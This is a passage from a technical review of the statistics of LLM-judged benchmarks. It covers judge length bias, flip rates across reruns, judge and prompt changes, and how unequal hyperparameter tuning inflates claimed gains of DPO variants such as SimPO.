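All 21 values are also oddly close to zero. Even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if the better models in the set tended to write longer or shorter answers than the others. Perhaps they didn't, but the calculation, which uses every pair in both orders, could also explain the values. If the length difference changed sign when the answers were swapped but the recorded verdict did not, the results from the two orders would cancel out for any consistent judge. Others could check this with the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release.

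The results for GPT-4o-mini, one of the audit's judges, give a reason for doubt. Its scores had a correlation of 0.01 with answer length on MT-Bench, yet it lowered a model's score by 63% in Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues' experiment with concise answers. Lost content may explain part of that drop, but the judge can evidently still react strongly when a model starts to write more or less, which is the change that matters in a tuning study. The audit also leaves out GPT-4 Turbo, the usual judge in tuning papers.

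Recent papers still have good reason to report length, as Chen and colleagues do for AdaDPO. They list a preference for verbosity among GPT-4 Turbo's known biases. They also argue that AdaDPO relies less on length than DPO, because its length-controlled win rate exceeded its raw one by a wider margin than DPO's did in 14 of 16 settings. But this margin mostly reflects how long the answers are compared with the baseline's, and AdaDPO's were shorter than DPO's in 12 of the 16 settings, so it is not separate evidence of better content.

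The answer lengths are more informative. On AlpacaEval 2, the average answer went from 1,976 characters before tuning to 1,933 after DPO and 1,908 after AdaDPO. Chen and colleagues had no length-controlled score for Arena-Hard. DPO raised the score there by nearly 17 points while the average length fell from 589 to 525, so a general preference for longer answers can't explain the gain.

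## Repeating the measurement: reruns, different judges and small prompt sets

A second measurement of the same gain will usually give a slightly different number. If a paper reports a gain of two points and a repeat could easily have shown zero or four, the result is weak evidence for the tuning method. Repeating the measurement shows how much of a gain could be luck, but it can't reveal a bias that affects every run equally.

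### What can change between measurements

The benchmark's makers could have chosen other prompts. The model could have given other answers, because it normally picks its words partly at random. The judge could have given other verdicts on the same answers. The researchers could have used a different judge, worded the judge's prompt differently, or trained the model from another random seed.

Published error bars often come from a bootstrap over prompts. A program draws a new set of prompts from the old one, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With one answer and one verdict per prompt, the interval also reflects random variation in the answers and verdicts, because each prompt's score includes it. The interval does not account for the choice of judge, the wording of the judge's prompt or the training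 seed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares versions of a new model using 10,000 resamples, acknowledges that its intervals leave out training variance and systematic grading errors.

Some researchers rerun a test on the same prompts and report how much the score varies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that this ignores the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Reruns would show no variation. But on a fresh set of 100 questions, each model's score would typically change by about five, so the order could easily reverse.

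### Sampling error and paired comparison

The standard error of an average score is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores for single questions and $N$ is the number of questions. For MT-Bench, $N$ is 80 rather than 160, because the two turns of a question are related. If $s$ is 2 points, the standard error is 2/√80 = 0.22, and a 95% interval extends about 0.44 either way.

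Real values of $s$ tend to be lower. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer every MT-Bench question ten times, then used the same five models as judges. Their variance estimates imply that $s$ is about 1.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 1.0 to 1.1 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The standard errors are therefore about 0.20, 0.17 and 0.12. The paper reports margins of roughly this size as 95% intervals, but 95% intervals should be about twice as wide.

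A gain is a difference between two scores, so it contains the sampling error of both. However, both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Subtracting the scores question by question removes this shared difficulty:

$$\text{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}{N}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. For two models with $s$ = 2 on MT-Bench, it has a large effect:

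| Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as if they had answered different questions) | 0.32 | ±0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | ±0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | ±0.28 |

Researchers can calculate $\rho$ for older models from AIMS's *MT-Bench*, a public table of GPT-4's ratings of 34 chat models. For other models, Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Wang's examples are mainly automatically graded coding and maths tests, so the rule is only a rough guide for judge-scored benchmarks.

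LSC-DPO scored 6.9 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 6.6. By this rule, the 0.3-point difference could be due to chance, because the margin is 0.33 to 0.39 when $s$ is between 1.5 and 1.8.

The standard error of a win rate $p$ over $N$ prompts is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At a 50% win rate, that is 2.2 points for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 1.8 points for AlpacaEval 2's 805, so the 95% margins of error are 4.4 and 3.5 points. The true figures are somewhat smaller because of ties and because AlpacaEval 2 uses probabilities instead of firm verdicts. DPO's gain of nearly 18 points in the AdaDPO paper is far larger than either margin. AdaDPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and its deficit on Arena-Hard are both under 2 points, which is within the margins.

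Pairing doesn't remove the random variation between a model's answers to the same prompt, but researchers can reduce it by averaging several answers to each prompt. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of the problems, the difference in scores has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging together lower this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

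Averaging may help even more when the two models are closely related, as they are in a tuning study. Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same model. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from sampling a single answer to each task. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for judged answers to open-ended prompts, but researchers could measure it in most tuning studies by sampling a few more answers to each prompt from each model.

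### Ten reruns of the same judge

Researchers usually set a judge's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero, and many assume this makes its verdicts repeatable. Ayyagari (2026) tested this in *Pinned and Still Unstable* by having each judge evaluate the same answers from ten models ten times at temperature zero, on all three main benchmarks. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

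The flip rate is the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same item, with a change from a win to a tie counted as a flip. MT-Bench has no pairwise verdicts, so its flip rate is how often the lead between two models changed on a question:

| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate | MT-Bench flip rate, first turn | MT-Bench mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
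| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

The pairwise flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts, ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, and most of the flips came from a minority of items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. For example, an item with seven wins and three losses has 21 disagreements among its 45 pairs of runs, a flip rate of 47%.

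Ayyagari did not establish why a judge changes its verdicts at temperature zero. Likely causes include rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is handling. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, and none came from OpenAI. The platform may also have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again, so the true flip rates could be higher. Stored verdicts may also partly explain Haiku's stability.

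These flips hardly affected the overall ranking Gemini produced. The sets of top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Only nearly tied models changed places, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% and swapped order in four of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed between more than half of the pairs of runs.

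Verdicts that flip between runs add little to the score's standard error. If a judge picks the tested model with probability $q$ each time it sees an item, two runs disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, twice the variance of a single verdict. A flip rate of 5% therefore means an average variance of 0.025, which over 500 prompts gives a standard error of √(0.025/500), or 0.7 points. The total standard error at a 50% win rate is 2.2 points, and a perfectly repeatable judge would lower it only to 2.1.

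Ayyagari found that the small number of prompts caused nearly all the uncertainty in model rankings. For each pair of neighbouring models in a ranking, Ayyagari ran a bootstrap over prompts and checked whether the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in at least 95% of the resamples. Between 2 and 7 of the 9 neighbouring pairs failed this test, depending on the judge and benchmark. Averaging each item's ten verdicts, which removes most of the judge's inconsistency, reduced the number of failures in only one of seven combinations of judge and benchmark, and only by one pair.

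Ayyagari concludes that gaps under 3 points on Arena-Hard or 0.2 on MT-Bench are too small to show that one model is better. These thresholds depend on the models tested. The 0.2 threshold on MT-Bench is reasonable for strong models, whose scores vary little between questions, but it should be closer to 0.3 or 0.4 for the smaller models in most tuning papers.

### Stable scores from unstable verdicts

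Flip rates can be much higher when two models are evenly matched. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) compared GPT-4.1 mini with the baseline, o3-mini, on the newer version of Arena-Hard, and chose this pair because the published result was close to 50%. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers three times with the standard prompt. The scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome from one run to the next.

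The score stayed stable because the changes largely cancelled out. Between the first two runs, judgments shifted towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 prompts and towards o3-mini on 49. A change of about a point still moved GPT-4.1 mini from 11th to 7th and back among 28 models, because several nearby models had almost the same score.

Part of the difference from Ayyagari's flip rates comes from the scoring. Yorke combined two verdicts, one for each order of the answers, and counted a tie in one order and a slight win in the other as a win. Treating those cases as ties lowered the rate only to 19.3%. The format of the judge's output may matter more. When GPT-4.1 gave a verdict without reasoning first, between 2.0% and 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun.

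In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied how many repeats it takes to settle a single verdict. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. This measure gives lower numbers than Ayyagari's. For example, if 14% of a pair's verdicts are in the minority, two runs have about a 24% chance of disagreeing. The trials randomised the order of the answers, so position bias may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

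At temperature zero, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the default temperature, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and raising that to 95% took 11 trials.

Yagubyan recommends at least 10 trials for any evaluation. This is sensible when single verdicts matter, for example as labels for preference tuning, but most benchmark scores don't need that many. Yagubyan found that a judge's repeated 1-to-10 ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so one rating could be off by more than a point. Averaging over MT-Bench's 160 turns reduces the standard error from this source to 0.05, well below the 0.12 to 0.20 from all sources together.

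### Changing the judge or its prompt

A different judge can change a score far more than a rerun. General leniency mostly cancels out of a gain, but judges can also disagree about how far apart two models are. These are MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues for the weakest of their five models and one of the strongest:

| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | −0.11 |
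| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39 | 8.81 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16 | 9.71 | 2.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99 | 8.49 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09 | 8.67 | 2.58 |

The three strongest judges agree closely on the size of the difference. Llama's scores show only a sixth of that difference, and Qwen's show none, so a weak judge could miss most of a real gain. However, the strong judges did not all pick the same model as the best of the top three, and GPT-5.2 ranked itself first.

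Ayyagari tested how well expected results hold up when the judge changes. The test used 15 pairs of models in which one seemed likely to win, for instance because its maker sells it as the more capable version. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of the 15 expected winners led in all ten runs, but only 8 did so with every judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 possible pairs of models in opposite orders.

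Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. This looks like self-preference, but a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers on that benchmark, and the judges may have differed in how they treated incomplete answers.

Even with the same judge, the wording of its prompt matters. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 with eight versions of the instructions, each at least twice, to separate the effect of wording from the variation between reruns. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts, about 7 points more than reruns alone would explain, but lowered the overall score by only 0.5 points. Asking for a verdict without reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes, many of them to ties, and lowered the score by 4.1 points, from a narrow lead for GPT-4.1 mini to almost exactly even. That version also dropped several other instructions, so the lack of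 reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

In a separate test with the standard prompt, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed the score by 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points. Scores from two papers that use different judges or judge prompts can therefore differ by several points on identical answers. Yorke had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate.

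An older study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), compared prompt versions using human labels. GPT-4 checked short answers to factual questions against a reference. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52 with a plain prompt, 0.63 with worked examples, and 0.73 when the prompt also told it not to overthink.

### Scores near the ceiling

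The MT-Bench scores in Ayyagari's study ranged from 7.64 to 9.58 depending on the judge, so a score means little unless the paper names the judge. The 9.58 was Gemini's average. Since all ratings were whole numbers up to 10, at least 58% of Gemini's must have been 10, and tuning can't raise those. A judge that gives most answers full marks may therefore show a small gain for a large improvement.

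These averages aren't directly comparable with standard MT-Bench scores, because Ayyagari's judges saw each second turn without the first. With Gemini as the judge, the leading model changed in 7.5% of second-turn comparisons between two models, compared with 5.4% of first-turn comparisons. The missing context may also have affected the average scores.

Whole-number ratings can hide differences anywhere on the scale. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B rate answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts from 1 to 5, then compare the same answers in pairs. The ratings and the comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of cases. In some of these, the lower-rated answer won the comparison, and in others there was a clear winner between two answers with equal ratings.

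Their remedy is to request a rating on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge splits its probability between 80 and 90, the result falls between them. This reduced conflicts to 14.9%. The method needs access to those probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also can't separate two answers if the judge assigns all its probability to the top rating for both.

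### Panels and divided budgets

The usual response to disagreement between judges is to average several of them. Verga and colleagues popularised this with a panel of three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the ranking from human votes in Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4. Kendall correlation measures how often two rankings put pairs in the same order. The values fit a ranking of nine models, in which case the panel matched the human order on only two more of the 36 pairs than GPT-4 did.

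Panels work best when their members make different mistakes, and LLM judges often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel carries as much information as

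$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a similar dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

Kohli also found about two effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, so the problem isn't limited to sentence logic. However, researchers need human labels to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel still protects against picking an unusually poor judge, but it can't remove a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for markdown.

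A panel need not cost more than a single judge. Zhu and colleagues propose giving the first question to one judge, the next question to another, and so on in rotation. They start from a formula for the variance of one model's benchmark score:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(v_q + \frac{v_a}{m} + \frac{v_e}{mk}\Big) + \frac{v_g}{k}\Big(1 - \frac{k-1}{J-1}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $m$ the number of answers to each, and $k$ the number of judges drawn from a pool of $J$. The variances measure differences between questions ($v_q$), differences between a model's answers to one question ($v_a$), leftover noise ($v_e$), and differences in how generously the judges score ($v_g$). Adding questions shrinks every term except the last, which only more judges can reduce.

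They compared ways to spend five judge calls per MT-Bench question and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| How the five calls were used | Wrong top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Five answers, with the judges in rotation | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, rotating judges almost never picked the wrong model, but using a single judge still did about half the time. "Wrong" here means different from the average of these five judges, including the weak Qwen model, and that average may not match what people prefer.

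Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a single MT-Bench score to differences in how generous the judges are. That figure overstates the problem for tuning gains, because a judge's constant generosity raises the old and new models' scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If judges rotate between questions, researchers can make it cancel by sending both models' answers to a given question to the same judge. Judges would still disagree about the size of the gain, which researchers could see by calculating it separately for each judge.

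### What a claimed gain needs

Before running a comparison, researchers can calculate how large a gain the benchmark is likely to detect. For the 95% interval to exclude zero in four out of five repeats, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. The figures below use Wang's rule of thumb and assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points on MT-Bench and a win rate near 50% on the other two benchmarks:

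| Benchmark | Prompts | Smallest gain it will usually detect | Prompts needed for a smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 0.47 | about 440 for a gain of 0.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 6.3 points | about 2,200 for a gain of 3 points |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 4.9 points | about 2,200 for a gain of 3 points |

If the two models' scores correlate at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the detectable gains fall to about 0.30, 4.0 and 3.1. Researchers should therefore calculate the interval from the paired differences on their own prompts rather than from two separate error bars. For a length-controlled win rate, this requires refitting the length adjustment in every resample.

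Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five more times and publishing the scores from every run. Five reruns are enough to reveal an unusually unstable judge, but averaging them barely improves precision. With a flip rate of 5% on Arena-Hard, averaging lowers the standard error from 2.24 points to 2.14. Sampling new answers for each rerun would be better, because it also averages out random variation in the answers and needs no extra judge calls. Cost is rarely an obstacle, as Ayyagari's full experiment cost about $5,000, or roughly $13 for each judge to score one model's answers on all three benchmarks once.

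Ayyagari also recommends using at least two judges from different model families, because a gain that appears with only one of them may reflect that judge's bias. Yorke suggests choosing a few alternative judge prompts in advance and rerunning each one, so that readers can distinguish the effect of the wording from variation between identical runs. Choosing in advance matters because researchers who try eight prompts and report the one with the largest gain tend to overstate the improvement.

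An interval calculated this way applies to two particular trained models. Training both again from new seeds could produce a gain outside the interval, so a claim about the tuning method itself needs several training runs.

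## Retraining rival methods under equal conditions

A gain can persist across reruns, with a different judge and on a larger set of prompts, and still not be caused by the method that a paper proposes. It may come from a better learning rate, better training data or a lucky training run, any of which could also have raised the older method's score. To test whether the new method caused the gain, researchers have to train the rival methods themselves, with the same starting model, the same data and an equally thorough search for good settings.

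### One results table from 2024

In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues trained models with SimPO, DPO and seven other methods in four settings. In the two "base" settings, they first put a raw model through supervised fine-tuning. In the two "instruct" settings, they started from chat models that the makers had already tuned. Each cell gives DPO's score, then SimPO's:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 |
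|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% → 21.5% | 10.4% → 16.6% | 5.9 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% → 32.1% | 16.3% → 21.0% | 6.3 → 6.6 | 7.6 → 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% → 22.0% | 15.9% → 23.4% | 6.5 → 6.6 | 7.7 → 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% → 44.7% | 32.6% → 33.8% | 7.0 → 7.0 | 8.0 → 8.0 |

SimPO leads DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, it leads by at most 0.3 points when GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers and has no lead when GPT-4 grades them. In the instruct settings, all nine methods score within 0.4 points of each other on MT-Bench with either judge.

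Meng and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench's "poor separability". They suspect that small differences in MT-Bench scores are due to chance, because the benchmark has few questions and grades answers one at a time. They consider the other two benchmarks more informative.

Meng and colleagues took more care than most to compare the methods fairly. They warn that earlier papers may have reported weak baselines for lack of tuning, and they searched for good settings for every method. However, they searched more settings for SimPO than for DPO. For DPO they tried three values of $\beta$. For SimPO they tried two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$, the target margin between the winning and losing answers. With four learning rates each, a full search means 12 DPO models and 48 SimPO models. Reporting the best of more models gives a method more chances of a lucky score. If all settings were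 equally good and every score had an independent random error of one point, the best of 12 would score about 1.6 points too high and the best of 48 about 2.2.

### How good settings can pass for a good method

DPO is very sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on a grid of learning rates and $\beta$ values. They used an LLM judge's comparisons of the resulting models to compute Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best model should beat the worst 84.5% of the time. DPO's gain over the model before preference tuning was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before tuning.

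Suppose somebody renames DPO, tunes the renamed method carefully and compares it with "standard DPO" at one of the poor settings. The renamed method wins by a wide margin, although the two methods are identical. No judge could detect the error, because it is given only the answers, and the winning answers may really be better. The error is that the paper credits a new method for a gain that came from tuning.

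Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, describe a milder form of this as common practice, in which a paper compares the new method's best result from a broad search with a baseline at fixed default settings. They ran a broad search for DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, and scored the answers with a reward model. At their best settings, the three methods performed almost equally, with SimPO beating DPO on 51.1% of prompts and losing on 47.5%. At the 75th percentile of each method's runs, where the settings were less well chosen, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%.

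SimPO therefore has an advantage in that experiment because it is easier to tune. This matters to anyone who can do only a few training runs, but it does not show that SimPO produces better models. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU hours, which helps explain why few papers tune their baselines this thoroughly.

Copying a baseline's settings from an earlier paper is unreliable. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for one model size or dataset often do badly on another. A baseline also needs tuning on the same kind of score that the paper will report, rather than on validation loss (the DPO loss on held-out pairs). In the same study, the settings with the lowest validation loss for the smallest model scored worst on the chat benchmarks.

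A gain credited to the loss function can also come from the training data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual design by keeping DPO and its settings fixed and changing only the preference dataset. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average over 14 benchmarks, most of them scored without an LLM judge, was 50.1 before DPO and between 50.2 and 54.0 after it, depending on the dataset. Some of that range may arise because the fixed settings suited some datasets better than others.

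Meng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they relabelled the training pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct with a stronger reward model. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, a gain nearly twice the original gap between DPO and SimPO. With the better labels, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO still had the higher length-controlled win rate because its answers were shorter.

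*ξ-DPO* (2026), a newer variant, reports higher AlpacaEval 2 scores than SimPO reached after several rounds of careful tuning, but describes its MT-Bench results only as competitive. Part of its argument is that it needs less tuning, so the comparison depends on how well SimPO's hyperparameters were searched.

### Eight methods in one pipeline

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison on the usual benchmarks. They tested eight methods using the same two training stages, supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and then preference tuning on UltraFeedback. For most methods they tried at least six values of $\beta$ with three or four learning rates, and they compared each method at its best-performing settings.

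Two of the eight, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine both stages in one loss and have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part into its own stage and added a $\beta$. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, the first change alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Tuning $\beta$ later added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. Much of ORPO's deficit in older tables may have come from its training pipeline, although the version that roughly matched DPO differs slightly from the published method.

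These are the final results. The first three columns of scores are for Llama 3.1 8B, with Kimi K2.5 as the MT-Bench judge. The last is the average on six maths tests for Qwen 2.5 14B, tuned on maths data and graded without a judge:

| Method | Type of loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | – | 10.3% | 2.6% | 4.14 | 24.0% |
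| DPO | pairwise | 26.8% | 19.0% | 5.31 | 32.8% |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2% | 19.1% | 5.22 | 32.3% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7% | 21.5% | 5.31 | 31.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3% | 20.9% | 5.52 | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2% | 17.3% | 5.16 | 30.8% |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2% | 15.1% | 5.09 | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2% | 15.2% | 5.14 | 31.0% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8% | 13.5% | 4.96 | 30.8% |

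SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard, with overlapping intervals. Most of the AlpacaEval 2 scores have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend 1.5 to 2 points either way. In the closest setting in the SimPO paper, Llama 3 8B base, the leads were 3.8 and 7.5 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse.

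The result for IPO, a variant that replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, changed even more. On the Mistral base model, Meng and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 11.8% for IPO, almost ten points behind SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues got 24.5% for IPO and 23.1% for SimPO. Their best setting for IPO's main constant was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value Meng and colleagues had tried. The two teams also used different starting models and sampling settings, so the wider search may not explain the whole change. Still, it shows that baselines can be badly tuned even when researchers set out to tune them.

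One difference did remain. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on how far the winning answer's score is ahead of the losing answer's. The other four have pointwise losses, which push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \phi(r_w - r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores that the model in training implicitly gives to the winner and the loser, such as $g(y)$ in DPO. Suppose they are 3 and 1, and $\beta$ is 1. DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(2)$, or 0.13, so the pair has little effect on training. ASFT's loss is $-\log\sigma(3) - \log\sigma(-1)$, or 1.36, nearly all of it from the second term, which is large because the loser's score is above zero. ASFT therefore keeps adjusting the model on a pair that it already ranks correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues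 think that this takes up capacity that a pairwise loss would use for harder pairs, and they reproduced the effect in a very small neural network.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods average 5.1 points more than the pointwise methods on AlpacaEval 2, 4.9 more on Arena-Hard and 0.25 more on MT-Bench. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the real division gives the largest difference in the expected direction on every benchmark. The p-value for each is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this permutation test can produce. These results are not independent, however, because all three benchmarks scored the same eight models. Every pairwise method also beats every pointwise one in the maths column, which is stronger evidence because it comes from another model family and involves no judge. On a three-billion-parameter Llama, the two groups barely differed on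 MT-Bench or length-controlled win rate.

The conditions weren't perfectly equal here either. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried seven settings for SimPO and about 18 for DPO. They also chose settings by their AlpacaEval 2 scores and then reported those same scores, which makes every method look somewhat too good. As a check, they averaged the scores of each method's three best settings, and every pairwise method stayed ahead of every pointwise one. As usual, the error bars leave out the variation between training runs.

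### Twenty variants and five seeds

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters using DPO and 19 variants. Each method was run with five random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. A program checked whether the final number was right, and no part of the study depended on an LLM judge.

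DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, and SimPO scored lowest at 38.2%. Taken alone, ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO looks significant (p = 0.013), as does the 3.9-point lead of another variant, DPOP (p = 0.019).

But Li made 19 comparisons. If no variant differed from DPO and the tests were independent, there would still be a 62% chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/19, or 0.0026. At that threshold, neither lead is significant. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it is worse. The same problem arises when researchers try many versions of a method and report the one that beat DPO, except that readers then can't tell how many tests to correct for.

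Li concludes that changes to the loss function yield negligible gains, but the data do not support a claim that strong. Li says five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, yet ORPO's four-point lead over DPO was not significant at the corrected threshold. Given that threshold and the variation between seeds, a variant would need a true lead of seven or eight points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The uncorrected 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points, so ORPO may well be better than DPO on this test.

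In Li's early runs, a default in the code that shuffles the data gave every seed the same order, and DPO scored exactly 51.18% three times. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three working seeds each. SimPO, which had scored 43.4% with the accidental order, then scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%. The accidental order had put its score almost five points above the average of the new runs, so comparing single training runs can easily mislead.

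Li also mentions that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with identical losses on all five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies, which varied between seeds for every variant. The retrained runs are therefore safer evidence. IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5% in those runs and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%, which is another hint that other methods can beat DPO.

At seven billion parameters, the order reversed. SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%. Supervised fine-tuning, the best of the five retrained methods at the smaller size, came last with 76.4%. Li did not repeat these runs after fixing the shuffling fault, so each figure effectively reflects a single training run. The ranking also depends on how the program reads answers. These scores count only answers in the required format. Under a looser rule that extracts the number from free text, SimPO drops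 to 81.0%, behind DPO, IPO and KTO.

A defender of SimPO has a stronger objection, which is that Li never tuned it. Li says that each variant ran with its published defaults, but the listed settings for SimPO are $\beta$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, and Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. SimPO's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar p_w - \bar p_l) - \gamma\big),$$

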